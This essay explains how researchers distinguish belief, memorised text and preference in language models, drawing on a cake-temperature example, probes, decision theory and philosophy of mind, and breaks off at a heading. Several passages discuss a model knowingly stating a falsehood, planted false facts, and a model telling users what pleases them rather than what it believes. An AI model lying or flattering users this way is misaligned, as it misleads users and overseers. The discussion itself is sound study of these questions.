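# Belief, memory and preference in language models: how they differ, how to tell them apart, and why it matters for alignment

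## What do belief, memory and preference mean when said of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. People often explain its behaviour in terms from human psychology, saying that it remembers a passage, believes a claim or prefers one kind of answer. These terms name different causes of behaviour, but any of them can produce the same sentence.

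Suppose a model tells its user that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The example comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studies how deeply models take up false facts that researchers plant in them. The model may be reciting text that appeared often in its training data, as a person can recite a line of verse without having a view on what it says. It may take 450°F to be the right temperature. Or training may have rewarded it for saying 450°F, perhaps because the people who rated its answers liked that one, while everything else about the model is still consistent with 350°F.

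We cannot tell from one answer which explanation is right, but further questions can help. Slocum and colleagues asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. If a model is only repeating a sentence about cakes, we have little reason to expect 450°F to appear in its oven code.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about the difference because deception depends on belief, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. A model that believes 450°F is right and says so is mistaken, while one that believes 350°F is right and says 450°F may be lying. The remedy also differs, because correct recipes may correct a mistaken belief without changing a trained habit of saying the wrong thing.

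### Weights, context and training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of computations called layers. At each layer, the model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and recomputes every list. The last layer produces a probability for each token that might follow. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and a low one on "banana". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

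The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. They change during training but not during ordinary use. The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. Internal activations are the lists of numbers that the layers produce while the model processes that text, and they last only as long as the computation does.

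Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers give the model the beginning of a passage and adjust the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. The procedure doesn't separately check whether the text is true, so a misprint in a cookbook pushes the weights towards repeating it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In one part, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. In another, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces several answers to one request, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

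Post-training may change the beliefs a model acquired in pretraining, as well as its preferences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that imitation and reward alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over a neutral core. Rewarding a model for answering "450°F" might therefore change only what it says about cakes, or it might also change what it takes to be true of them. Some products do have filters outside the weights. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose official app censors political topics partly through the trained weights and partly through server software that interrupts or overwrites answers. A refusal in such a product may come from the software and be no evidence about the model.

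Researchers who have access to the activations can look for signs of truth and falsehood there. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train separately from the model. They run many statements of known truth value through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer for each statement, and fit a formula of this kind:

p(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The expression *w* · *h* multiplies each number in *h* by a coefficient and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. After fitting *w* and *b*, the researchers apply the probe to a new statement, such as the one about cakes. The probe receives only *h*, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the method to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. They also note that a clean separation between true and false statements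 may reflect some property other than truth. If the true statements in the training set happened to be more familiar, for instance, the probe could be measuring familiarity.

### Defining the three by what they do

No one can identify a belief in a language model by the shape of a component. Philosophers face the same difficulty with people, and a common answer is functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Similarly, a hard drive may be plastic or steel and may work by magnetism or by laser, but what makes it a hard drive is what it does for the computer.

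The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) lists four such causal relations that philosophers have often seen as characteristic of belief. Someone who reflects on premises from which a claim plainly follows typically comes to believe the claim. Someone who perceives something attentively in good conditions typically forms beliefs about it. Someone who wants a result and believes an act would bring it about typically comes to intend the act. And someone who believes a claim typically asserts it when conditions favour sincerity. Assertion is only one of these relations, and it depends on conditions favouring sincerity, which may not hold for an assistant trained by reward.

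When applied to a language model, "belief" means a state that represents a claim as true, responds to evidence, and guides inference and action across many tasks. For a model that takes only text as input, the text it receives takes the place of perception. This definition makes no claim about consciousness and leaves open whether any state inside current models satisfies it. It meets Lin's demand that words like "belief" be reserved for carefully specified functional roles.

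Memorised content is text, or a set of associations, that the weights store and the model can reproduce, whether or not the model treats it as true. For example, a model can complete a nursery rhyme in which a cow jumps over the moon without any effect on its answers about orbital mechanics. A claim can be both memorised and believed, as "water boils at 100°C" probably is for most people who learned it at school.

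A preference is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes or outputs over others, given what the model believes. Economists often follow revealed preference theory, which defines a preference as a pattern of choice. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*. Under the economists' definition, any model in the cake puzzle that said "450°F" would by definition prefer saying it, whatever the cause. Only the explanatory sense lets us ask the puzzle's question, which is whether a preference, a belief or a stored sentence produced the answer.

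### Direction of fit

Beliefs and preferences differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the basket holds margarine where the list has butter, the mistake is in what the man did if the list is the shopper's, and in the record if it is the detective's. As Thompson (1998) describes in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, the detective corrects the mistake by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to match the world, while a desire or preference is like the shopper's.

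Michael Smith, a philosopher of action, turned the picture into something closer to a test. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder seems to perceive that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive and dispose its holder to make *p* true. We can test the cake model in a similar way by putting several standard recipes in its context, all with 350°F. A belief in 450°F should weaken, but a preference for saying "450°F" need not. A model with that preference might use 350°F correctly in its oven code and still answer "450°F" to anyone who asked.

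Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's contrast fails as a definition. A driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead but still believes that the road is dry. Appearances drive out a belief only if the person takes them to be accurate, which is already a belief, so the definition is circular. Some desires don't fit the definition either. A fair-weather fan wants a football team to win but stops wanting this as soon as the team starts losing, and it would be odd to conclude that she had only believed it would win.

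An experimenter can still test for belief, because a test needs only a sign that usually accompanies belief, to be weighed alongside other signs. But the driver example shows that before counting a model's refusal to change its answer as evidence of preference, the experimenter has to find out whether the model treats the contrary evidence as at all credible. A model that keeps answering 450°F after reading one recipe that says 350°F may have a preference for its answer, or it may believe the answer and treat the recipe as a misprint.

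### Credence and utility

Belief comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for certainty that a claim is false and 1 for certainty that it is true. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, combines the two. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act *A* is

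EU(*A*) = Σ P_A(*o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P_A(*o*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs *A*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Many theorists interpret this probability as the agent's credence. According to the theory, the agent should perform the act with the highest total.

Suppose that a model has credence 0.1 that cakes bake at 450°F and credence 0.9 that they bake at 350°F, and that a correct answer has utility 10 and a wrong one utility 0. Then:

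EU(say 450°F) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1  
EU(say 350°F) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The model should say 350°F. Changing either the credences or the utilities can reverse this. If the two credences are swapped, the totals swap too, and the model says 450°F because it is wrong about cakes. If the credences stay the same but training adds 12 to the utility of saying "450°F", whether or not it is correct, the totals become 13 for 450°F and 9 for 350°F. The model then says 450°F even though it is not wrong about cakes.

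The utilities represent how strongly an agent prefers each outcome as well as how it ranks them, and a change in strength can change the agent's choice even when the ranking stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry and 10 for staying dry without one, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8, the ranking and the probability of rain are the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

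The formula describes a pattern of choices, and a model could fit the pattern without calculating the sum. The formula also doesn't naturally account for recitation. When a model produces a sentence because the prompt resembles the start of a stored text, the sentence need not reflect a credence in the claim or a utility attached to saying it.

### Where a model's memory can lie

"Memory" is ambiguous because a product built on a language model can hold information in several places. Lin distinguishes the weights, the current context and stores outside the model.

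The weights hold a lossy, biased compression of the training data. Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially famous or formulaic ones, but most output recombines patterns from many sources. If 450°F is stored in the weights, it will be available in every new conversation until someone retrains or edits the model.

An in-context record is information that the model can re-read in its current context, such as a recipe the user pasted in ten lines earlier. In a new conversation without that text, the model no longer has access to the recipe's oven temperature, 450°F.

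An external store is a database, user profile, or file of notes that the product keeps. If a user saved the note "my cakes bake at 450°F", software may fetch it weeks later and insert it into the context, where the model reads it like any other text. This is usually what has happened when an assistant appears to recall an old conversation. Lin points out that some users overlook how the particular product is set up when they imagine that the model learns from every chat, or that it can keep nothing from one chat to the next.

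Knowing where a claim is stored narrows down the explanation of an answer and shows where to correct it, but it does not show whether the model believes the claim. A model given a recipe in its context may rely on it or may respond that the temperature looks too high. Belief is hardest to identify in the weights, because memorised sentences and any lasting beliefs would both be stored there.

### A model's own beliefs and its user's

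Many papers with "belief" in the title study whether a model can keep track of what another person believes, which psychologists call theory of mind, rather than what the model itself believes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue and that in reality it is red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. The researchers swapped parts of the activations between runs and found that the models keep the colour in a general-purpose place with no mark of whose view it is, and that separate activity at the position of the question selects Anna's view or reality. They take no position on whether the models themselves have beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, traced success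 on similar puzzles about other people's beliefs to components that register a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world.

It is easiest to confuse what a person believes with what is true when that person is the user. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describes KaBLE, a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one example, a user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of reporting his belief.

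Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked into the cause. They gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", varying the verb. The right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models' accuracy averaged 48.3% across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Adding an instruction not to check facts raised this to 80.7%. Evidently the models could do the task, but without the instruction they had often answered whether X was true instead.

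If a user writes "I believe cakes bake at 450°F. Do I believe that?", a correct "yes" doesn't show whether the model itself believes it. A mistaken "no" may be better evidence of the model's own belief, since the model has probably answered whether cakes bake at 450°F instead of whether the user believes they do.

To say that a model has a belief of its own, we also have to specify what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates: the base model, a single instance of it with a particular text in context, or the model in a persona, a character it adopts through a prompt or training. In one experiment they let models reason about a case, split the run into independent continuations, and compared the degrees of belief measured in each. Beliefs shifted during the reasoning, so one conversation can arrive at a view that the base model does not share. Similarly, a model prompted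 to play a baker who insists on a very hot oven may repeatedly answer "450°F", and the belief, if there is one, may belong only to that persona.

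## Why treat a model's beliefs as a separate thing at all?

Someone could accept the definitions of belief, memorised content and preference and still doubt that we need all three, because a complete account of how a model's weights and input produce the answer "450°F" would never have to mention a belief. There are three arguments for mentioning one: a single belief predicts many different outputs once we know the model's goals; beliefs, memorised content and preferences change for different reasons; and they go wrong in different ways. The first argument is the strongest, and the third shows less than it seems to.

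### One belief, many outputs

Suppose the cake model believes that cakes bake at 450°F. It will recommend 450°F to a user who wants a good sponge, suggest something hotter to a novelist who wants a character to burn a cake, and name some other temperature if it is instructed to mislead a rival baker. If the model had only stored a sentence about cakes, we would have no reason to expect its advice to the novelist, and if it merely favoured saying "450°F", it would say that to the rival too.

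The saving grows with the number of goals. If 20 facts about baking are each relevant to the same 10 goals, a list of separate rules needs 200 entries, one for each pairing. With beliefs and goals we need 30 entries, plus the principle that an agent does what it believes will serve its goals. We would also expect correcting one belief to change the model's behaviour under all ten goals, whereas a list of 200 separate rules gives us no reason to expect ten of them to change together.

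Wilder, who writes about what he calls "LLM psychology", defends talk of belief on similar grounds. He thinks it is useful when an agent behaves coherently enough for us to predict its actions from what it believes and wants. If we could learn nothing about an agent's response to one situation from its response to another, we couldn't describe it as having beliefs. But he warns that predictability is not enough, and that any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange combination of beliefs and preferences. A model that tells one user to bake a cake at 450°F and the next to bake it at 12°F might believe that the chemistry of cakes changes by the minute. To rule this out, we need a standard for what an agent ought to believe given its information.

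The argument therefore depends on how coherent models are. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, checks whether a model's answers to related questions agree, and larger models pass these checks more often. This gives the argument some support, but a model could pass by memorising several related sentences. Memorisation less easily explains agreement across different goals, as in the oven code that Slocum and colleagues asked for.

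### What makes each of them change

If belief, memorised content and preference are different causes, we should be able to disturb one and leave the others alone. In an ideal case, we would expect the following:

| | Contrary evidence | A reworded question | Different stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that cakes bake at 450°F | Weakens the belief | No effect | No effect on the belief, though the model may act differently |
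| Memorised sentence containing "450°F" | No effect on the stored text | May stop the model recalling it | No effect |
| Preference for saying "450°F" | No effect | Little effect | A large enough cost outweighs the preference |

Every column of the table is harder to apply to real models, starting with evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that believing a claim requires being able to give it up when faced with strong counter-evidence. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so it might seem unable to give up any claim. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do learn from text in their context, which changes their activations. They concede that this reply may work only for the temporary beliefs a model forms while processing a conversation. The weights would then hold representations that guide the model's answers but never respond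 to evidence.

In the cake example, a good recipe might get the model to answer 350°F for the rest of the conversation, but it would answer 450°F again at the start of the next one. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too. But a forgetful person doesn't usually go back to exactly the same mistake every time. It may be better to say that the weights hold a disposition to answer 450°F until the model is shown otherwise, which also fairly describes many human beliefs.

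If a model gives the same answer to many paraphrases of a question, it probably isn't reciting memorized text. A changed answer is less informative, because the model may have been reciting or may have misread the new question, as the models Nguyen and Salim tested often did when asked what a user believed.

Stakes help to distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A fire inspector may believe that a bakery's oven runs at 350°F and still plan for 500°F because an underestimate could be fatal. What she accepts varies with the practical stakes, but her belief should vary only with the evidence. Acceptance also guides action across many tasks, so a model that merely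 accepted 450°F could pass the smart-oven test. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, and they recommend observing the model's behaviour while varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

Testing whether a belief changes with the stakes is easier in people than in models. An experimenter can offer a person money for a correct answer, but as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model can't receive the payment and might not care about it. The experimenter can only describe the stakes in the prompt, which also gives the model new information. A warning that someone will be hurt if the temperature is wrong may suggest to the model that the obvious answer is a trap. If its stated credence then falls, we can't immediately conclude that the credence never reflected a belief. People's beliefs also drift towards what they want to be true, so a state can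 be a belief even if the stakes have some influence on it.

### Different ways of going wrong

A belief is mistaken if it is false, and a recitation is mistaken if it departs from the original. A preference can be bad without being false or inexact. If a model recites a cookbook's misprint perfectly, the recitation is correct, and the model is mistaken only if it also believes what it recited.

We judge outputs by these three standards, but that doesn't yet show that a model contains three kinds of state. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives three examples. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire". We check these answers against history, a nursery rhyme and a novel, but Shanahan argues that the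 model does the same thing each time, producing a likely continuation.

The argument from error is therefore not enough without the argument about change. If a model withdraws a claim about the Moon landing when it reads good evidence against it, but keeps completing the nursery rhyme whatever it reads about stars, then the two differ in the model and not only in how we interpret them.

Frequent errors don't prove that a model has no beliefs. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) uses the term "performance–existence fallacy" for inferring from poor performance that a system has no mental states. Children invent facts and give irrelevant answers, and adults hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, but nobody concludes that they believe nothing. Errors do count against attributing a specific belief if they are so irregular that the attribution no longer helps us predict anything.

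### Which systems can believe?

The arguments so far assume that a model could be the kind of thing that has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what that takes.

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then brings it up while watching a video about molluscs. On this view, Kai stored a representation and retrieved it while watching the video. For the representation to count as a belief, Kai must also be able to use it in reasoning and in working out how to get what Kai wants. Likewise, a sentence stored in a model's weights would count as a belief only if the model could use it in these ways.

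The philosopher Fred Dretske used marine bacteria as a simple example of representation. Some of these bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that poisons them. The magnets represent the direction of safer water. Dretske did not credit the bacteria with beliefs, because he thought a believer needs many such representations, partly learned, that work together to guide behaviour.

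Dispositionalists care less about what goes on inside a believer. For them, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true. In the encyclopedia's example, an alien named Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. We would say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if we knew nothing about what is in his head. But the same belief leads to different behaviour in people with different desires. In 1937, for example, a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it. A dispositionalist therefore has to look at more than what a person or a model asserts.

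Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system believes whatever we must attribute to it to make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a version by Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Because each definition depends on the other, an interpreter has to work out a model's beliefs and preferences together. They still differ in that a desire sets what counts as success, while a belief describes the world in which the action would succeed.

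Many of these accounts allow machines to have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies them to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with components such as written memories and plans, and concludes that such agents can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of accounts. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which requires a believer to share the internal organisation that psychology discovers in humans. Language agents are an easy case, though, because their memories and plans are written in English. It is harder to assess whether a model believes a claim that exists only in its weights.

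### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. Nearly every account of belief requires one or both.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, this doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board, because the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and worked out the board from the moves. Researchers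 test for this by editing the activations so that the probe reads a black square as white. Othello-GPT's moves then change to suit the altered board, so it was using the representation.

Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to get from the board to its next move. That would be a problem for the argument from prediction, because a model could represent the board accurately and still act on it through something like our list of 200 rules. Correcting one representation might then change its behaviour in some situations but not others.

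Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action suggestive but inconclusive. They cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after playing the responder. This could be strategy, but it could equally be the earlier text influencing the later output. Coding agents are better evidence because they break an objective into parts, write code across many files, run tests and revise the plan when it fails. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't engage in long-term planning, but these agents now do.

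Goldstein and Levinstein still see reasons for caution. A coding agent gets its goals from the user, starts each session without memories of the last, and has tendencies that come from a mix of training and prompts. The first two reasons don't seem decisive, since employees also take goals from their employers and many agents now keep notes between sessions. The third is more worrying because it makes behaviour unstable, so a small change in the prompt can produce a very different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

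They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs. Or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is not always honest. The second reply only works if beliefs are separate from preferences over outputs. It also needs evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the unstable answers, because otherwise any inconsistency could be explained as lying.

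### Is it only predicting the next word?

Shanahan's objection is more basic than instability. He argues that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Suppose a user asks which country is south of Rwanda and the model answers "Burundi". It may have registered that "Burundi" is likely to follow those words, but that isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also register that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and those words state no fact for it to know. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. The title of Lederman and Mahowald (2024), *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, draws a similar comparison.

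In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Herrmann and Levinstein argued that the objection rests on confusing what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, and she uses those beliefs to make the profit. Similarly, a model that can tell true claims from false ones may predict text better. For example, getting the physics right helps it continue a physics textbook accurately.

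The reply establishes only a possibility, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim more. They cite work in evolutionary theory on conditions in which learning about the world isn't beneficial, and they conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Next-word prediction seems to provide a mixed incentive. Knowing the truth helps a model predict accurate text, but much of what people write is wrong, and a model has to learn their mistakes to predict that text. We might therefore expect good predictors to represent both what is true and what various people say, and a probe could pick up either.

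A related objection, made in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), is that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens, because training is token prediction from start to finish. This too infers the means from the goal. The investor's goal is returns, but she also has beliefs about companies. But the objection has more force on theories that make the content of a state depend on what it was selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that training selects for states that track the world when tracking the world improves prediction. The Othello experiment fits their answer, since the edited activations corresponded to squares on a board, and the board never appeared in the training data.

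In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what models ultimately are. He thinks the word applies most naturally when someone checks whether a pot is full of water and adjusts what they say and do to match what they find. Neither a bare model nor a simple chatbot can do this. The word fits better as developers add vision, web access, the ability to run code, and a body. Many current systems have several of these, so Shanahan's view permits more talk of belief now than when he first wrote. It also implies that a belief may belong to the whole system, including its tools, even if the weights alone don't have it.

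Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that a model only predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is nothing more and therefore worthless. Likewise, the fact that a model predicts text doesn't show that it does nothing else. A sceptic could add that prediction explains everything the model does, but nobody has shown this, and Cappelen and Dever think it begs the question by assuming from the start that the model doesn't understand or answer anything. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that anything that does these things has beliefs and desires.

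That starting point is hard to apply to the cake puzzle. If "answering" only means producing a suitable reply, a recitation can be an answer. If it means sincerely reporting a belief, then whether the model answered is what we are trying to find out. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT has beliefs, we still need to know which of its outputs express them.

### What would hold the belief?

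*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes training text as the work of many writers with different beliefs and desires. A model trained on this text begins with no commitment to any one set of beliefs, and the context narrows down whose beliefs the next passage will reflect. If a prompt reads like a post on a flat-earth forum, a good predictor will continue it with flat-earth claims, but it would be strange to say that the model's beliefs about the shape of the Earth have changed.

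The philosopher David Chalmers offers a term for such cases in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He defines a "quasi-belief" as a state that a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. For example, a coding assistant that consistently writes commands for Linux quasi-believes that it is working on a Linux machine. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

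Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide which quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In the cake puzzle, the prefix "quasi-" lets us set aside whether the belief is real, but we still have to find out whether the model quasi-believes 450°F or only quasi-prefers to say it.

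Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. He prefers a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, whose earlier text passes from each machine to the next. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains a single cart although computers around the world maintain it. One alternative is the model itself, meaning the abstract set of weights, but the same weights may support thousands of conversations that contradict one another. Another is a hardware instance, a copy running on particular chips, but a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines.

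Smolin and Wilder also list the persona as a candidate. Keeling and Street (2026) argue that personas, which they call "characters", can have beliefs. They disagree with Jonathan Birch, who regards characters as projections by the user. He argues that several language models may contribute to one character in a single conversation, so there is no one continuous mind behind it.

What counts as evidence for a belief depends on who or what is supposed to hold it. Suppose the model that says 450°F when playing a baker says 350°F when playing a food scientist. If the model is the believer, the answers conflict and weaken the case for either belief, but there is no conflict if each character has its own belief. A researcher who wants to claim that the *model* believes 450°F has to show that it gives that answer across conversations and characters, while a claim about one thread needs testing only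 within that thread. But if we introduce a new believer every time the answers disagree, no inconsistency could ever show that there was no belief.

### Could belief and preference be one state?

All of this treats belief and preference as two things that combine to produce action. The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We can learn by reason that a fire is hot, but we pull our hand away because we want to avoid pain. Hume thought that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything and so can't be true or false. His modern followers add that beliefs and desires are distinct states, so any belief could in principle occur with any desire.

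If this is true of models, a researcher should in principle be able to change the cake model's beliefs without changing its preferences, or the reverse. In practice, training aimed at one may change the other, because they share the same weights. That wouldn't refute Hume, since the same training can change two separate things.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are always distinct. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a single state that represents the world, as a belief does, and also moves its holder to act, as a desire does. The usual examples are moral. Someone who sees that a friend needs help may be moved to help by that recognition alone. Followers of Hume, including Michael Smith, reply that a person can have the recognition without the motivation. A severely depressed person may still judge that she ought to help her friend but feel no inclination to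 do it.

Dretske's bacteria show that a simple system can use one state in place of a separate belief and desire. The magnet indicates where the safer water is and also turns the bacterium towards it, and the bacterium has no separate desire for safety. A language model could have states like this. When a user asks for something dangerous, one internal state might both represent the request as harmful and push the output towards a refusal. If that state were a besire, no edit could remove the push towards refusal without also removing the representation of harm. A model that complied with such requests while still correctly classifying them as harmful would be evidence of two states, as the depressed person is in the human case.

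A different proposal reduces desire to belief, so that wanting something is believing that it would be good. A version of this already appears in work on models. Friedman and Duede report that one of the features Cappelen and Dever use to identify desire is a disposition to believe that the desired thing is good. If desire were only a belief of this kind, a researcher could measure a model's preference for long answers by measuring its credence that long answers are good.

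David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that no such equation can hold in general for an agent that learns rationally. Let V(*A*) be how much the agent desires *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C(*G*) be its credence that *A* would be good. The proposal is that

V(*A*) = C(*G*)

In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, V(*A*) is the value the agent expects supposing *A* is true. Learning that *A* is true therefore leaves V(*A*) unchanged. But the agent's credence in *G* becomes C(*G* | *A*), the credence in *G* given *A*. For the equation to hold both before and after the agent learns *A*, C(*G* | *A*) must always equal C(*G*).

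New evidence can break that equality. Let *A* be "the answer will be long" and *G* be "a long answer would be good". Suppose the agent gives each of the four combinations of true and false a credence of 1/4. Then C(*G*) and C(*G* | *A*) are both 1/2, as the proposal requires. If the agent then learns that at least one of *A* and *G* is true, three combinations remain, each with a credence of 1/3. C(*G*) rises to 2/3 because *G* is true in two of the three, but C(*G* | *A*) is still 1/2. The equation now gives V(*A*) two different values.

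Defenders have replies to Lewis's argument. Huw Price (1989) proposed matching desire to C(*G* | *A*) instead, which avoids the contradiction. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) pointed out that the argument depends on Lewis's choice of decision theory, and that in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, learning *A* can change how desirable *A* is. Lewis's argument also concerns ideally rational agents, and a language model may not update its credences as such an agent would. A model's preferences could follow its beliefs about what is good closely enough that the two look like the same state in one experiment. To find out whether they are the same, a researcher would have to give the model new evidence and check whether they still change together.

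Both proposals are most plausible for judgements about what is good, right or harmful. When a model says that an answer is helpful, or that a request is wrong, its belief and its preference may be very hard to separate. A belief about baking temperature is easier to separate from preference, because a model can believe that cakes bake at 450°F whether it wants to bake the cake, burn it or mislead a rival.

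## How does believing something differ from remembering it?

In people, belief and memory usually go together. Someone who remembers that salt is sodium chloride also believes it, and philosophers often describe memory for facts as roughly the retention of a belief. But a person can also remember a claim they don't believe, or believe one they never stored in memory. These cases help show what a language model would need, besides a good memory, to believe that cakes bake at 450°F.

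### Memory without belief

"Remembering" (Martin and Deutscher, 1966) gives the best-known example of someone remembering something without believing it. A painter agrees to paint an imaginary scene and produces a detailed farmyard. He thinks he has made it all up, but his parents recognise a farm that he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the farm even though he doesn't believe it ever existed, because nothing else would explain the likeness.

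The picture counts as a memory because of where it came from. To count as a belief, it would have to affect what else the painter thinks and does, for example by leading him to look for the farm. Similarly, a language model asked to invent a news story may reproduce a real article from its training data without treating its events as having happened.

The painter remembers a scene rather than a statement, so someone could reply that remembering *that* something is the case still requires believing it. In *Relationism about memory*, Noordhof calls it debatable whether memories of that second kind are always beliefs. A closer parallel to a memorised sentence is the child in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she really understands it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggests that at some point she half believes it, because she can rule out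 some but not all of the possibilities the sentence excludes. On this account, no sharp line separates a memorised sentence from a belief.

Belief can also go beyond anything in memory. Most people believe there are fewer than eleven planets, although few have ever memorized that sentence, because they can derive it at once from the fact that there are eight. Likewise, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should also believe they bake above 412°F, even if its training text never stated this.

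### Combining with other beliefs

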